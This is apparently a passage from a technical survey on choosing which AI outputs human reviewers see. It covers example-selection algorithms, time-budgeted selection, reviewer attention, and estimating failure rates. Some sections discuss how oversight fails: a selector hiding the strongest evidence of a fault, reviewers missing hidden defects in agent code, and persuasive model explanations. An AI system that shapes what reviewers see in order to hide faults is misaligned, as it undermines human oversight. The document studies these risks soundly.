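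MMD-critic is also a poor choice for comparing groups, such as the outputs of two versions of a system. It summarises each group separately, so the prototypes it picks may show what the versions have in common. *Comparative Document Summarisation via Classification* (2018) found that MMD-critic did significantly worse on comparison tasks than methods designed for them. One alternative in that study keeps the reward for a small discrepancy between prototypes and their own group, and adds a reward for a large discrepancy from the other groups.

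### Choosing examples that teach

Bayesian Teaching treats the selector as a teacher and the reviewer as a learner. It chooses the examples most likely to lead the learner to a specified belief about the system. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the general rule:

P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) · P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ | x′) · P(x′)

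Θ is the belief the learner should reach, and x is an example or a set of examples. P_L(Θ | x) is the probability that a model of the learner assigns to Θ after seeing x. P(x) is a starting preference among the candidates, which can favour simple ones. The sum runs over all candidates x′. The result, P_T, is the probability that the teacher shows x.

Suppose a newsgroup classifier relies on a post's headers and ignores its subject, but a reviewer initially thinks it is equally likely to use either one. The teacher can show one of three posts, all with the header word "Posting". The first is by an atheist, and the classifier labelled it "atheism". Both explanations fit this label, so the reviewer's belief in the header explanation stays at 50%. The second is by a Christian but has the same label, which would raise that belief from 50% to 90%. The third has an unclear subject and would raise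 it from 50% to 60%. If P(x) is the same for all three, the teacher shows them with probabilities of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. A selector can draw from these probabilities or take the best candidate, the second post.

The rule works only if somebody already knows Θ. It suits a developer who has found a flaw and wants to explain it to others, but not a reviewer who is looking for unknown flaws. The formula also works equally well when Θ is false, because it does not include a check of the belief against the system.

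*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested the rule on 631 people. Participants judged ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, by predicting which of two categories it had chosen for a photograph, for example "barn" or "flagpole". Some also saw four example images, two from each category, which were either helpful according to Bayesian Teaching or a random mix of helpful and unhelpful ones. Some saw saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the network's answer. The network was wrong on two thirds of the test photographs.

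| Correct predictions | No explanation | Helpful examples and saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| When the network was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the network was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

People without explanations mostly assumed the network would choose the same category they would. They predicted its answers well when it was right and badly when it was wrong, and this difference was larger for categories they knew well. Explanations made people more willing to expect a mistake.

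The overall gain depends on how often the network was wrong in the experiment. If the two groups kept the same success rates with a system that is right 80% of the time, people without explanations would predict 74.7% of its answers correctly, and people with explanations 71.9%. At these rates, explanations improve overall accuracy only if the system is wrong in more than about 36% of cases. A reviewer who mainly wants to catch errors might still accept lower overall accuracy.

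Most of the improvement in catching errors seems to have come from the saliency maps. Showing examples, compared with showing none, made no significant difference overall. Compared with random examples, helpful examples made people better at predicting the network's answers when it was right, especially in unfamiliar categories, but had no significant effect when it was wrong. The helpful examples in this experiment would therefore be of limited use to someone looking for failures.

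The chosen examples can only be as good as the model of the learner. Yang and colleagues used ResNet-50 itself as the learner, with a different final layer that could learn from a few examples. This worked partly because people and the network tended to confuse the same categories. The network was a poor match for people when it misclassified an image from a category it usually got right, and a reviewer would most want to understand surprising errors of this kind. A selector with a poor model of its reviewer will choose confusing examples, and its own score won't reveal the problem.

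### Evidence that the reviewer can interpret

A selector that models the reviewer may have a reason to withhold informative evidence. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses this mathematically, without an experiment on people. In its model, an algorithm chooses which features a person sees, and the person uses them to make a prediction. The main example is a doctor who estimates a patient's risk from a few medical tests. The algorithm selects features instead of whole examples, but an algorithm that selects examples for a reviewer faces the same choice of whether to withhold informative evidence.

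Each test i has a true weight a_i, which measures how informative it is, and a weight h_i that the doctor gives it. The tests are independent and share a common scale. If the doctor is right about the average patient, the expected squared error of the prediction is

Σ (a_i − h_i)² over the tests shown + Σ a_i² over the tests hidden

Showing a doctor a test result removes the error from not knowing it, but adds the error from giving it the wrong weight. The algorithm should therefore show a test only if the weight the doctor gives it is off by less than the true weight itself.

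| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if hidden | Error if shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

Showing only tests 2 and 3 gives the lowest total error, 0.0925. Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor overrates it so much that showing all three raises the error to 0.2525, higher than the 0.14 from showing none.

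This calculation requires an accurate model of the doctor. If the model set the doctor's weight for test 1 at 0.4, the algorithm would predict an error of only 0.0125 from showing all three, but the actual error would be 0.2525. Noti and colleagues found that mistakes in the model do less harm when the features differ widely in value, because a moderate error then doesn't change which features the algorithm picks.

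A doctor who never sees test 1 also never learns to read it. Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. Showing all three tests gives an error of 0.2525 for the first patient and none afterwards, while showing only tests 2 and 3 gives an error of 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one. By the third patient, showing all three tests has the lower total error. In general, the algorithm should choose more informative features the more weight it gives to future accuracy and the more efficiently the person learns.

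Noti and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that hides evidence in this way is simplifying the problem or manipulating the person. The mathematics is the same either way. Their view depends on the stakes. They find it reasonable for an algorithm to introduce a doctor to a new blood test, but undesirable if patients undergo expensive or invasive tests when the algorithm could have recommended more informative ones. A reviewer of an AI system could object on similar grounds if a selector left out the strongest evidence of a fault because people tend to misread it.

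### Inputs that excite a unit most

Researchers who study the inside of a neural network often want to know what a single neuron responds to. A neuron produces a number, its activation, for every input. The standard method is to run many texts through the network and read the ones that produce the highest activations. If these texts are all about the same thing, the researcher concludes that the neuron represents it.

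*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that this can be seriously misleading. For neuron 221 of BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, the top sentences in one dataset strongly suggested song titles, or perhaps their grammar. But among 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. Outside the first dataset, the top sentences also pointed to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. Anyone who looked at only one dataset would have found a clear pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion.

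Other neurons besides neuron 221 showed this too. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the study's four datasets.

Part of the explanation is that BERT's internal representations of sentences cluster by dataset, and a simple classifier can tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. The neuron's activation measures how far a sentence lies in one direction in the space of these representations. Within each cluster, the sentences farthest in that direction tend to lie close together, so they resemble each other, whatever the direction represents. Similarly, someone who looked only at Italy, where the northernmost villages are in the Alps, might decide that "north" means mountains, even though the northernmost town in Denmark is a fishing port.

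The top ten examples are also only about one in 6,000 of the 58,645 sentences. A neuron might activate most strongly on song titles but moderately on many other things, and moderate activations are much more common. The top ten would then show how the neuron behaves in rare cases and leave out most of what it does in the network.

One remedy is to choose examples from across the range of activation, such as a few from each tenth. In a related analysis, the BERT study divided sentences by activation level and checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as activation increased. Choosing examples across the range suits automated interpretation, in which a language model reads the examples and writes a description of the neuron. If the model also sees sentences with moderate and low activation, it can reject a description that fits only those with the highest activation.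 But sentences with lower activation are usually more varied, so the description may become vague.

A neuron could respond fairly consistently to song titles in one dataset and to something else in another, so sampling across activation levels within one dataset would not have exposed the illusion. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* therefore recommends running such experiments on several datasets. The choice of neurons also affects what a reviewer sees. The methods in the 2023 survey consider only neurons that score highest on some measure of importance, and the reviewer then sees the most extreme inputs to these neurons.

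### Moments when an agent's choice matters

A game-playing agent makes thousands of decisions, and most of them hardly matter. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018, makes a short video summary from the states in which the choice of action matters most. It identifies these states using Q-values, the agent's estimates of how much reward it will eventually get if it takes a given action now.

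*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the importance of a state in HIGHLIGHTS as the largest difference between its Q-values. A later study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), uses the gap between the best action and the second best:

I(s) = Q(s, best action) − Q(s, second-best action)

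These measures can disagree. Suppose an agent has three possible moves with Q-values of 10, 9 and −10. The first measure is high, at 20, because the worst move would be a disaster. The second is only 1, the gap between the best two moves, because the agent has two good moves and needs no skill to find one. In a state with Q-values of 10, 2 and 1, the first measure is 9 and the second is 8. The second measure therefore ranks this state well above the other one, because only one move is good.

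The selector scores the states the agent passes through and builds the summary from clips of the highest-scoring ones. Several of these states may be almost identical, such as when a ghost closes in on Pacman in the same corner. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore measures the distance between states and avoids picking very similar ones.

In the human study of HIGHLIGHTS, participants watched summaries of three Pacman agents with different amounts of training and judged which played better. *Interestingness Elements* reports that the importance measure helped participants rank the agents correctly, compared with other ways of making summaries. This study tests how well people judge a system more directly than the fox-sorting task does, but ranking these three agents is easier than finding a specific fault in one good agent.

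Watching an agent can reveal behavior that people would not expect from its reward rules. In the 2022 study, a Pacman agent received 1 point for an ordinary pill and 5 for a power pill, and lost 10 for dying. It focused very strongly on ordinary pills, even though power pills earned more points.

HIGHLIGHTS can miss an agent's mistakes because it relies on that agent's own Q-values. If the agent hasn't learned that a ghost is dangerous, its Q-values for moving towards the ghost and moving away will be about the same. The state then gets a low score and is left out of the summary, even though it shows the agent's worst mistake. Because the summary consists of dramatic moments, it also doesn't show how the agent behaves most of the time. The method needs Q-values, which agents built on language models do not normally produce, so choosing examples from their records would require another measure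 of when a decision matters.

### Which examples people choose themselves

People also follow their own rules when they explain something with examples. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to explain a classifier's mistakes on handwritten digits and doodles by changing the images. Many algorithms for this task look for the smallest change that would alter the classifier's answer, but people made larger changes that brought the image closer to a prototype of the other class.

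In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) studied how people choose whole sets of examples. They showed 24 adults three invented species of alien, each a series of pictures that changed gradually from one creature into another. The participants chose one, two or three pictures to teach trainees to recognise the species.

When people could choose only one picture, the most common choice was the middle of the series, with only 26.4% of choices. Each end got 12.5%. When people chose two pictures, they most often picked the two ends, and when they chose three, they most often picked both ends and the middle. The chosen pictures were much farther apart than random ones would have been.

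Qiu and colleagues then compared these choices with four selection rules. The first picks the pictures with the highest average similarity to all the others. The second chooses a set in which every picture in the series is similar to at least one chosen picture. Its score is the similarity formula that Nian and colleagues used, without the weights for confidence. The third picks pictures that are as different from each other as possible, and the fourth adds the scores from the second and third. All four used similarities from neural networks trained on photographs. The table gives the average gap between each rule's choices and people's, measured by how typical and how spread out the choices were. The figures are for the network that matched people better, and a lower number means a closer match.

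| Rule | Two pictures | Three pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Most typical individually | 0.425 | 0.517 |
| Representative as a set | 0.117 | 0.033 |
| Most different from each other | 0.180 | 0.039 |
| Representative and different | 0.063 | 0.040 |

Ranking pictures one by one did worst because it chose several from near the middle. Rules that scored the set as a whole did much better. With three pictures, the last three rules were almost equally good, so the data hardly distinguish between them.

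People in the workshops on the AI grader similarly wanted to see the ends, the tests with zero and full marks. But they were looking for errors, while Qiu and colleagues asked people to teach a category that varied along a single line. Qiu and colleagues also did not test whether anyone learned the species better from the pictures people chose than from those chosen by the rules.

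## How can selection account for the time each example takes?

Limiting the number of examples doesn't account for how long each one takes to read. A three-word translation may take a few seconds and a long agent record ten minutes. If the reviewer has 20 minutes, the selector can choose more than they have time to read, or choose slow examples when quicker ones would show the same thing.

Suppose the five explanations from the earlier example, x1 to x5, take 30, 90, 60, 25 and 40 seconds to read. Submodular pick chose x2 and x5, which together take 130 seconds. Replacing x2 with x3, which shows the same two features, would save 30 seconds.

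### A limit on total minutes

One solution is to limit the total reading time instead of the number of examples. If t_i is the number of seconds that example i takes and T is the time the reviewer has, the selector looks for the set V that achieves

maximum c(V), subject to Σ t_i ≤ T over the examples in V

Choosing the examples that give the most coverage within a fixed review time is a knapsack problem, named after a hiker who wants the most useful load within a weight limit. Greedy selection needs only a small change to handle it. In each round, it picks the example with the highest gain in coverage per second from those that still fit in the remaining time.

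The table shows the gains per second for a reviewer with 100 seconds.

| Explanation | Features | Seconds | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | f1, f2 | 30 | 0.100 (picked) | – |
| x2 | f2, f3 | 90 | 0.038 | does not fit |
| x3 | f2, f3 | 60 | 0.057 | 0.024 |
| x4 | f2 | 25 | 0.080 | 0 |
| x5 | f4, f5 | 40 | 0.050 | 0.050 (picked) |

After x1 and x5, 30 seconds remain. Only x4 fits, and it adds nothing, so coverage ends at 5.0. The best choice was x3 and x5, which take exactly 100 seconds and cover 5.414. Greedy selection missed this pair because it took x1 at the start for its high coverage per second, which left too little time for x3.

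### A price per second

A time limit gives the reviewer no reason to stop early. If the last ten minutes of a review would add almost nothing, the knapsack form fills them anyway. The alternative is to charge for every second. With a price p, the selector maximises

c(V) − p · Σ t_i

and stops when no remaining example adds more coverage than its reading time costs. The next table gives the net gain of each explanation at a price of 0.03 per second.

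| Explanation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2.10 (picked) | – | – |
| x2 | 0.71 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| x3 | 1.61 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| x4 | 1.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| x5 | 0.80 | 0.80 (picked) | – |

Greedy selection stops after x1 and x5, which together take the reviewer 70 seconds to read. Adding x3 would increase coverage by 1.41 but incur a time penalty of 1.80. It becomes worthwhile only if the penalty per second falls below about 0.024. If the penalty per second rises above 0.05, the reviewer should stop after x1.

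The two forms can select different sets. Reading x3 and x5 is the best use of 100 seconds, but no time penalty makes that pair the best choice. Any penalty low enough to justify reading x3 instead of x1 also justifies spending another 30 seconds to read all three.

Greedy selection can also do badly when reading time is subtracted from a record's value. Suppose one long record contains ten features, each with an importance of 1, and takes 300 seconds to read. Ten short records contain one of these features each and take ten seconds apiece. If each second subtracts 0.03, the long record has a net gain of 1 and each short one has 0.7. Greedy selection takes the long record, after which the short ones add nothing new. The ten short ones together would have given a net gain of 7. Ranking by gain per second avoids this particular mistake. *An Efficient Framework for Balancing Submodularity and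 Cost* (Nikolakaki and Ene, 2020) proves guarantees for several simple variants of greedy selection on problems of this kind. Some of these variants handle items that arrive one at a time, which would suit a reviewer who watches a system while it runs.

Setting the penalty for each second of reading is a harder problem. Coverage has no natural unit, so nobody can say offhand whether a second of reading is worth 0.03 of it. The scale of coverage also changes with the size of the collection. A feature's importance is the square root of its column total, so four times as many similar outputs double every feature's importance, and the reviewer then has to read more under the same penalty. A developer who uses this method has to reset the penalty for each collection.

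### What greedy selection guarantees when times differ

The 63% guarantee for greedy selection applies when the budget is a number of examples. Under a time limit, greedily picking the example with the highest gain per second has no such guarantee. Suppose a reviewer has 100 seconds, one example takes 1 second and adds 0.1 to coverage, and another takes 100 seconds and adds 9. Greedy selection takes the short example because it adds slightly more per second (0.1 against 0.09), and the long one no longer fits. The reviewer gets about 1% of the possible coverage, and with other numbers that fraction can be arbitrarily close to zero.

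The standard remedy is to compare the greedy set with the best single example and keep whichever covers more. The literature long cited a guarantee of 39.3% for this method, but the published proofs were faulty, according to *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2020) and *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021). The 2020 paper closed the gap in the proofs and raised the guarantee to 40.5%. The 2021 paper reports later work that placed the true value between 42.7% and 46.2%.

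Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026) settled the approximation ratio of Greedy+Singleton at about 42.9% in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β⋆≈0.42944*. Part of their proof is a computer search, which they ran with two separately written programs. Both programs follow the same specification, so an error in the specification would affect both.

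The worst case shows that greedy selection can do badly when a few long examples hold most of the value. Two long examples each take 46% of the available time and hold 43% of the value. Greedy selection instead picks many short examples, each of which repeats a small part of the long ones but gives slightly more value for the time it takes. By the time the short examples have used up the long ones' advantage, too little time is left for either long one.

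| Method | Guaranteed share of the best coverage |
|---|---|
| Gain per second alone | none |
| Stop at the first example that doesn't fit, then compare with the best single one | 35.8% |
| Skip examples that don't fit, then compare with the best single one | 42.9% |
| Greedy+Max | 50% |
| Partial enumeration | 63% |

Baliga and colleagues point out that stopping and skipping differ by only one line of code. They also warn that the guarantee no longer holds under a common adjustment, which divides the gain by the time raised to a power other than 1. A power below 1 favours one long example that fills the whole budget, while a power above 1 favours many very short examples.

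Greedy+Max, from *"Bring Your Own Greedy"+Max* (2019), checks which single example would have been the best addition at each stage of the greedy run. In the 100-second example it still returns x1 and x5. Partial enumeration finds the best pair, x3 and x5. It tries many small starting sets, completes each one greedily and keeps the best result, so one of its runs begins with x3 and then adds x5. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026), an overview of the field, credits the theorem on greedy selection under a knapsack limit to Sviridenko (2004). Partial enumeration takes a lot of computation, though, because 10,000 explanations form about 50 million pairs and each pair would need its own greedy run.

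This matters little when examples are short. If no example takes more than a tenth of the available time, selecting by gain per second alone guarantees 59% of the best possible total gain. In a 20-minute review, the guarantee approaches 42.9% only when greedy selection misses an example that takes almost nine minutes. Few newsgroup posts take that long to review, but an agent's record might.

A selector can also check how close its coverage is to the best possible for the examples at hand. The 2020 paper shows how to calculate an upper limit on the best coverage from the data. Dividing the selector's coverage by this limit gives a guaranteed share of the best, which is usually much higher than 40.5%. In the 100-second example, the crudest limit is 6.414, the total value of all five features. Even with that limit, a coverage of 5.0 is guaranteed to be at least about 78% of the best.

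### Choosing translations for people to rate

All of these methods need reading times, which nobody knows until the reviewer has read the examples. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, had to estimate them for machine translation, where people rate the output of competing systems. Raters took under 10 seconds on some three-word texts and more than three minutes on some passages of several sentences.

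The ratings are used to rank the systems, so the researchers scored each subset of texts on how closely its ranking matched the one from the full set. Their version of the knapsack problem is simpler than the one above because each text has a fixed usefulness and the selector adds these values up. Two nearly identical texts therefore both count in full. Zouhar and colleagues concede that this is generally wrong, but their first attempts to reward variety among the texts did no better.

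Their best selector for translation used an automatic quality metric and favoured texts on which the metric ranked the systems much as it did across the whole collection. It needed 71% as many texts as random selection to reach the same accuracy, and the figure was the same for a collection of summaries. The result depends on a good metric. With older metrics that only compare strings of characters or words, the selector did no better than random selection, and sometimes worse.

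However, the 71% refers to texts, not minutes. Raters tended to take longer on texts where the systems scored badly (correlation 0.33). Choosing hard texts can therefore reduce the number of texts without saving much time, which is one reason Zouhar and colleagues advise against choosing by difficulty.

To bring time into the selection, they estimated it from the length of the text:

estimated time = 33.7 + 0.15 · length

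The correlation between this estimate and the real time was 0.24, so length accounts for about 6% of the variation. The formula never predicts less than 33.7 seconds, although some texts took under 10. Even so, every selector improved when it was given a limit on estimated time. The table shows the percentage accuracy with which the chosen texts reproduced the full ranking. The first column of figures is the second minus the reported gain.

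| How the selector chose | Limit on texts | Limit on estimated time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.6 | 93.9 | 2.3 |
| Lowest average quality | 92.5 | 94.6 | 2.1 |
| Quality varies most between systems | 93.0 | 94.8 | 1.8 |
| Ranks systems like the full set | 93.3 | 94.5 | 1.2 |
| Outputs differ most | 93.0 | 94.4 | 1.4 |
| Hard texts that separate good systems from bad | 92.8 | 94.7 | 1.9 |

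Random selection gained the most, although it has no information about which texts are useful. This is probably because a time limit favours short texts, so more of them fit, and a larger sample gives a more reliable ranking. The accuracies of 94% and above therefore come mostly from reading more texts. The selectors' own contribution is their lead over random selection, which shrank once both had a time limit. For the selector that had needed the fewest texts, the lead fell from 1.7 points to 0.6. Selectors that had to judge usefulness from the source text alone, before any system had translated it, contributed even less, with results ranging from 0.2 points below random selection to 0.4 above.

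Preferring texts that are quick to read is harmless if the aim is to rank systems and short texts give as good a ranking as long ones. It is riskier when a reviewer is looking for faults, because the examples a system handles worst may also take the longest to read, and a selector that saves time would then tend to leave them out.

### What makes an explanation slow to read

Length predicts reading time poorly, partly because some material takes more work than other material of the same length. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how many seconds different parts of an explanation take the reader. They invented a system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Its explanations were short lists of rules, for example that an alien who is calm in rainy weather gets dairy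 or vegetables. The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and met the other criteria.

Each participant answered three kinds of question: what the system would recommend, whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, and whether that would change if one fact about the alien were different. The table shows how much each feature of the explanation added to the time people took to answer correctly.

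| Change to the explanation | Medicines (seconds) | Meals (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each rule's output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts spelled out in the rules instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +1.9 | +0.9 |

Adding new concepts increased the time people took by far the most. A concept here is a combination of conditions that several rules use, such as "rainy and calm". Naming and defining it separately made the rules shorter but slowed people down, possibly because they had to look up the definition. Repetition had no statistically significant effect, and the effects of lines and output terms were less certain for meals than for medicines.

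A selector could use such figures to estimate reading time from an explanation's content. At these rates, an explanation with five more lines and two more concepts takes about 17 seconds longer to read. These rates may not apply to LIME's lists of weighted words, which have no rules to trace.

The question affected how long people took as much as the explanation did. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a change would alter the outcome than to work out a recommendation. The time an example takes therefore depends on what the reviewer has to decide. It also depends on the reviewer's tools, since a good interface for agent records can spare reviewers much of the searching.

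Response times rose with complexity, but accuracy barely changed, and none of the changes to the explanations had a significant effect on it. Lage and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people spent longer on harder explanations and still got the answer right. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time cannot always take longer. The same complexity might then cause mistakes, but the experiment did not test that.

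### Choosing a model by response time

An earlier study, *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used response times to choose which model to adopt. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) observed that researchers usually judge how understandable a model is by an easily computed measure, such as the number of branches in a decision tree. They instead tested people directly, showing each participant a tree and one input and asking them to work out the tree's answer. A tree's score was a fixed maximum time minus the average time people took, so faster answers meant a higher score.

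Testing every candidate on people would have been too expensive, since the researchers had trained 500 trees for each dataset and kept those that were accurate enough. Their method tests one tree at a time and uses the results to predict the response times of similar trees, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tests the tree with the lowest value of

predicted time − uncertainty

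Suppose the method predicts that one tree will take 20 seconds, give or take 2, and another will take 22 seconds, give or take 6. Subtracting the uncertainty from each prediction gives 18 and 16 seconds, so the method tests the second tree, which has the lower value. That tree's predicted time is slightly longer, but it has a better chance of being very fast.

The researchers ran ten rounds on each of two datasets, with machine-learning researchers as participants. Response times fell to about those of the best trees that the usual stand-ins would have picked. Practice alone could not explain the improvement, because one person who took the same quiz ten times got only about two seconds faster. On mushroom data, the method chose the tree with the fewest branching points and the shortest paths, while on census data it chose one that used the fewest features, so no single stand-in would have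 found both trees.

The same approach could estimate t_i for a selector by timing people on a few examples and predicting the rest from similar ones. It would need readers whose times are reasonably consistent. In a pilot with online workers, response times varied so much between people that Lage and colleagues judged the method too expensive to run with such workers. A short response time also shows only that people followed the explanation quickly, which they can do just as well when it misdescribes the system.

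### How long people choose to look

Both the time limit and the price depend on the assumption that a reviewer will spend t_i seconds on example i. But people decide for themselves how long to look, and they often look only briefly. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 283 participants predicted which university students would drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made an initial prediction from some data, then saw an AI's suggestion and made a final prediction. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation of the suggestion, and in 44.8% of cases participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

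The format of the explanation greatly affected how long people took, although every format carried the same information. The final choice took 1.9 times as long with coloured highlights in the data as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a written text. When the AI agreed with a participant's first choice, the time fell by almost half. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer to prove they were reading. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it, and in all these cases the AI had agreed with the participant's own choice.

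Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took over 20 seconds. This does not show that reading for longer made answers worse, because people may have spent more time on the harder students. It also does not show that a glance was enough to check the AI. Someone who accepted every suggestion unread would have been right on 11 of the 15 students (73%), about the same as participants' final choices (72.3%).

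Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools about how they decide when to check the output. They looked more closely when the stakes were high, and less closely when they were short of time, uninterested in the task or confident in the AI. A run of good results also made them check less. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work, while others noticed they had skipped checks only after something had gone wrong.

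The researchers then observed 36 people as they worked with a coding agent on short Python tasks. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on those where they failed. Part of that difference must be time spent repairing the code, so five more minutes would not necessarily have led to success on the other tasks. Participants had little sense that they needed more time, since they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained.

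How people used the time also mattered. In 23 of the 71 tasks, they made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again. After seeing their first-round results, they were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round. However, more of the checks addressed the requirements, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%.

Task order may also affect whether people fix hidden defects. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as tentative because only six people contributed to the second figure. If the finding holds up, a selector could place a clear failure just before an example that needs close reading.

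### What time pressure does

A strict time limit can change how people judge, as well as how much they see. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested 28 participants who assessed medical images with an AI's advice. It measured reliance as how far a person moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. Average reliance was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. At those averages, if a person's first estimate was 20% and the AI's was 40%, their final answer would be 29.6% without time pressure and 30.8% with it. The difference is small, but it is in the wrong direction for a reviewer whose job is to notice when the AI is wrong.

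Spending more time on an example doesn't by itself make people's judgments more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people took much longer to respond when a language model had written its explanation to be extremely persuasive, but there was no corresponding change in their overall accuracy. It would be a mistake to select examples on the assumption that this extra time was a sign of careful checking.

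This makes records of past reviews a doubtful source for t_i. They show how long people looked, and people look only briefly at examples that seem fine. In the programming study's failed tasks, participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on code with a hidden defect and missed it, so a selector trained on those tasks would allow only 5.8 minutes for such code. A safer estimate would use the times of reviewers who caught planted faults, even though those times include some repair work.

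## When does a reviewer need a random sample instead?

Reviewers need a random sample when they want to know how often a system fails. The selectors described so far choose examples that show a new feature, represent a type, mark a critical moment or take little time to read. These examples usually differ from the rest, so their failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in the whole collection.

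### A wrong failure rate and how to correct it

Suppose a system has produced 10,000 outputs and a classifier flags 100 of them as suspicious. Half of the flagged outputs are bad, and so are 1% of the other 9,900. That makes 50 + 99 = 149 bad outputs, a failure rate of 1.49%. A reviewer who reads 50 outputs from each group will find, on average, 25 bad outputs among the flagged ones and 0.5 among the rest. The average failure rate in the 100 outputs read is 25.5%, about 17 times the true rate.

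The reviewer can correct this by weighting each group's failure rate by the group's share of the collection:

(100/10,000) · 50% + (9,900/10,000) · 1% = 0.50% + 0.99% = 1.49%

This estimate is right on average, but the result of a single review can be far off. The chance of seeing no failures among the 50 unflagged outputs is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. In that case, if half of the flagged outputs reviewed are bad, as expected, the estimate is 0.50%, a third of the true rate. One failure among the unflagged outputs raises the estimate to 2.48%, and two raise it to 4.46%.

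Reading 50 outputs from each group also estimates the failure rate only about as precisely as reading 75 drawn at random from the whole collection. Statisticians would say the sample has an *effective sample size* of about 75. Reading 100 random outputs would have given the reviewer a better estimate, but only one or two failures to learn from instead of 25.

### What a random sample cannot do

Suppose a reviewer reads 300 random outputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. If the reviewer instead reads 20 random outputs in a 20-minute review and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 14%.

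A 1% limit on the failure rate still allows up to 100 failures in 10,000 outputs. A fault that affects one output in 1,000 has a 26% chance of appearing in a sample of 300 outputs (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the reviewer must read about 3,000 outputs, which takes 50 hours at one minute each.

Researchers run into this limit when they study rare failures of language models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares estimated failure rates with direct counts for 41 targets, some with rates of only a few in 100,000. Direct sampling with the same number of labels as ALE found no failures for most targets. ALE does most of its sampling in a scan that needs no labels, and its estimates followed the direct counts even at the lowest rates.

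*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) deals only with the search for failures. A language model can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time, so one good answer does not show that the model handles the prompt reliably. After a brief first round, the study ranks prompts for further attempts by the results so far and by what they have in common with other prompts, without first estimating how often the model fails on each one.

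### Weighting each example by its chance of selection

The correction in the worked case also applies to selectors that don't divide outputs into groups. Let π_i be the probability that the selector shows output i to the reviewer, and let y_i be 1 if the output is bad and 0 if it is good. With N outputs in total, the estimated failure rate is

(1/N) · Σ y_i / π_i, summed over the outputs read

In the worked case, a flagged output had a 1 in 2 chance of selection and an unflagged one had a 1 in 198 chance. Each flagged failure therefore counts as two failures in the collection, and each unflagged failure counts as 198.

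The estimate is unbiased only if every output has some chance of selection and the reviewer knows that chance. Submodular pick doesn't qualify, because the outputs it passes over had no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for their absence. A sample chosen by hand by an interested party doesn't qualify either, since nobody can state the probabilities. The estimate also depends on the reviewer judging everything in the sample, because skipping the longest records changes the probabilities without recording the change.

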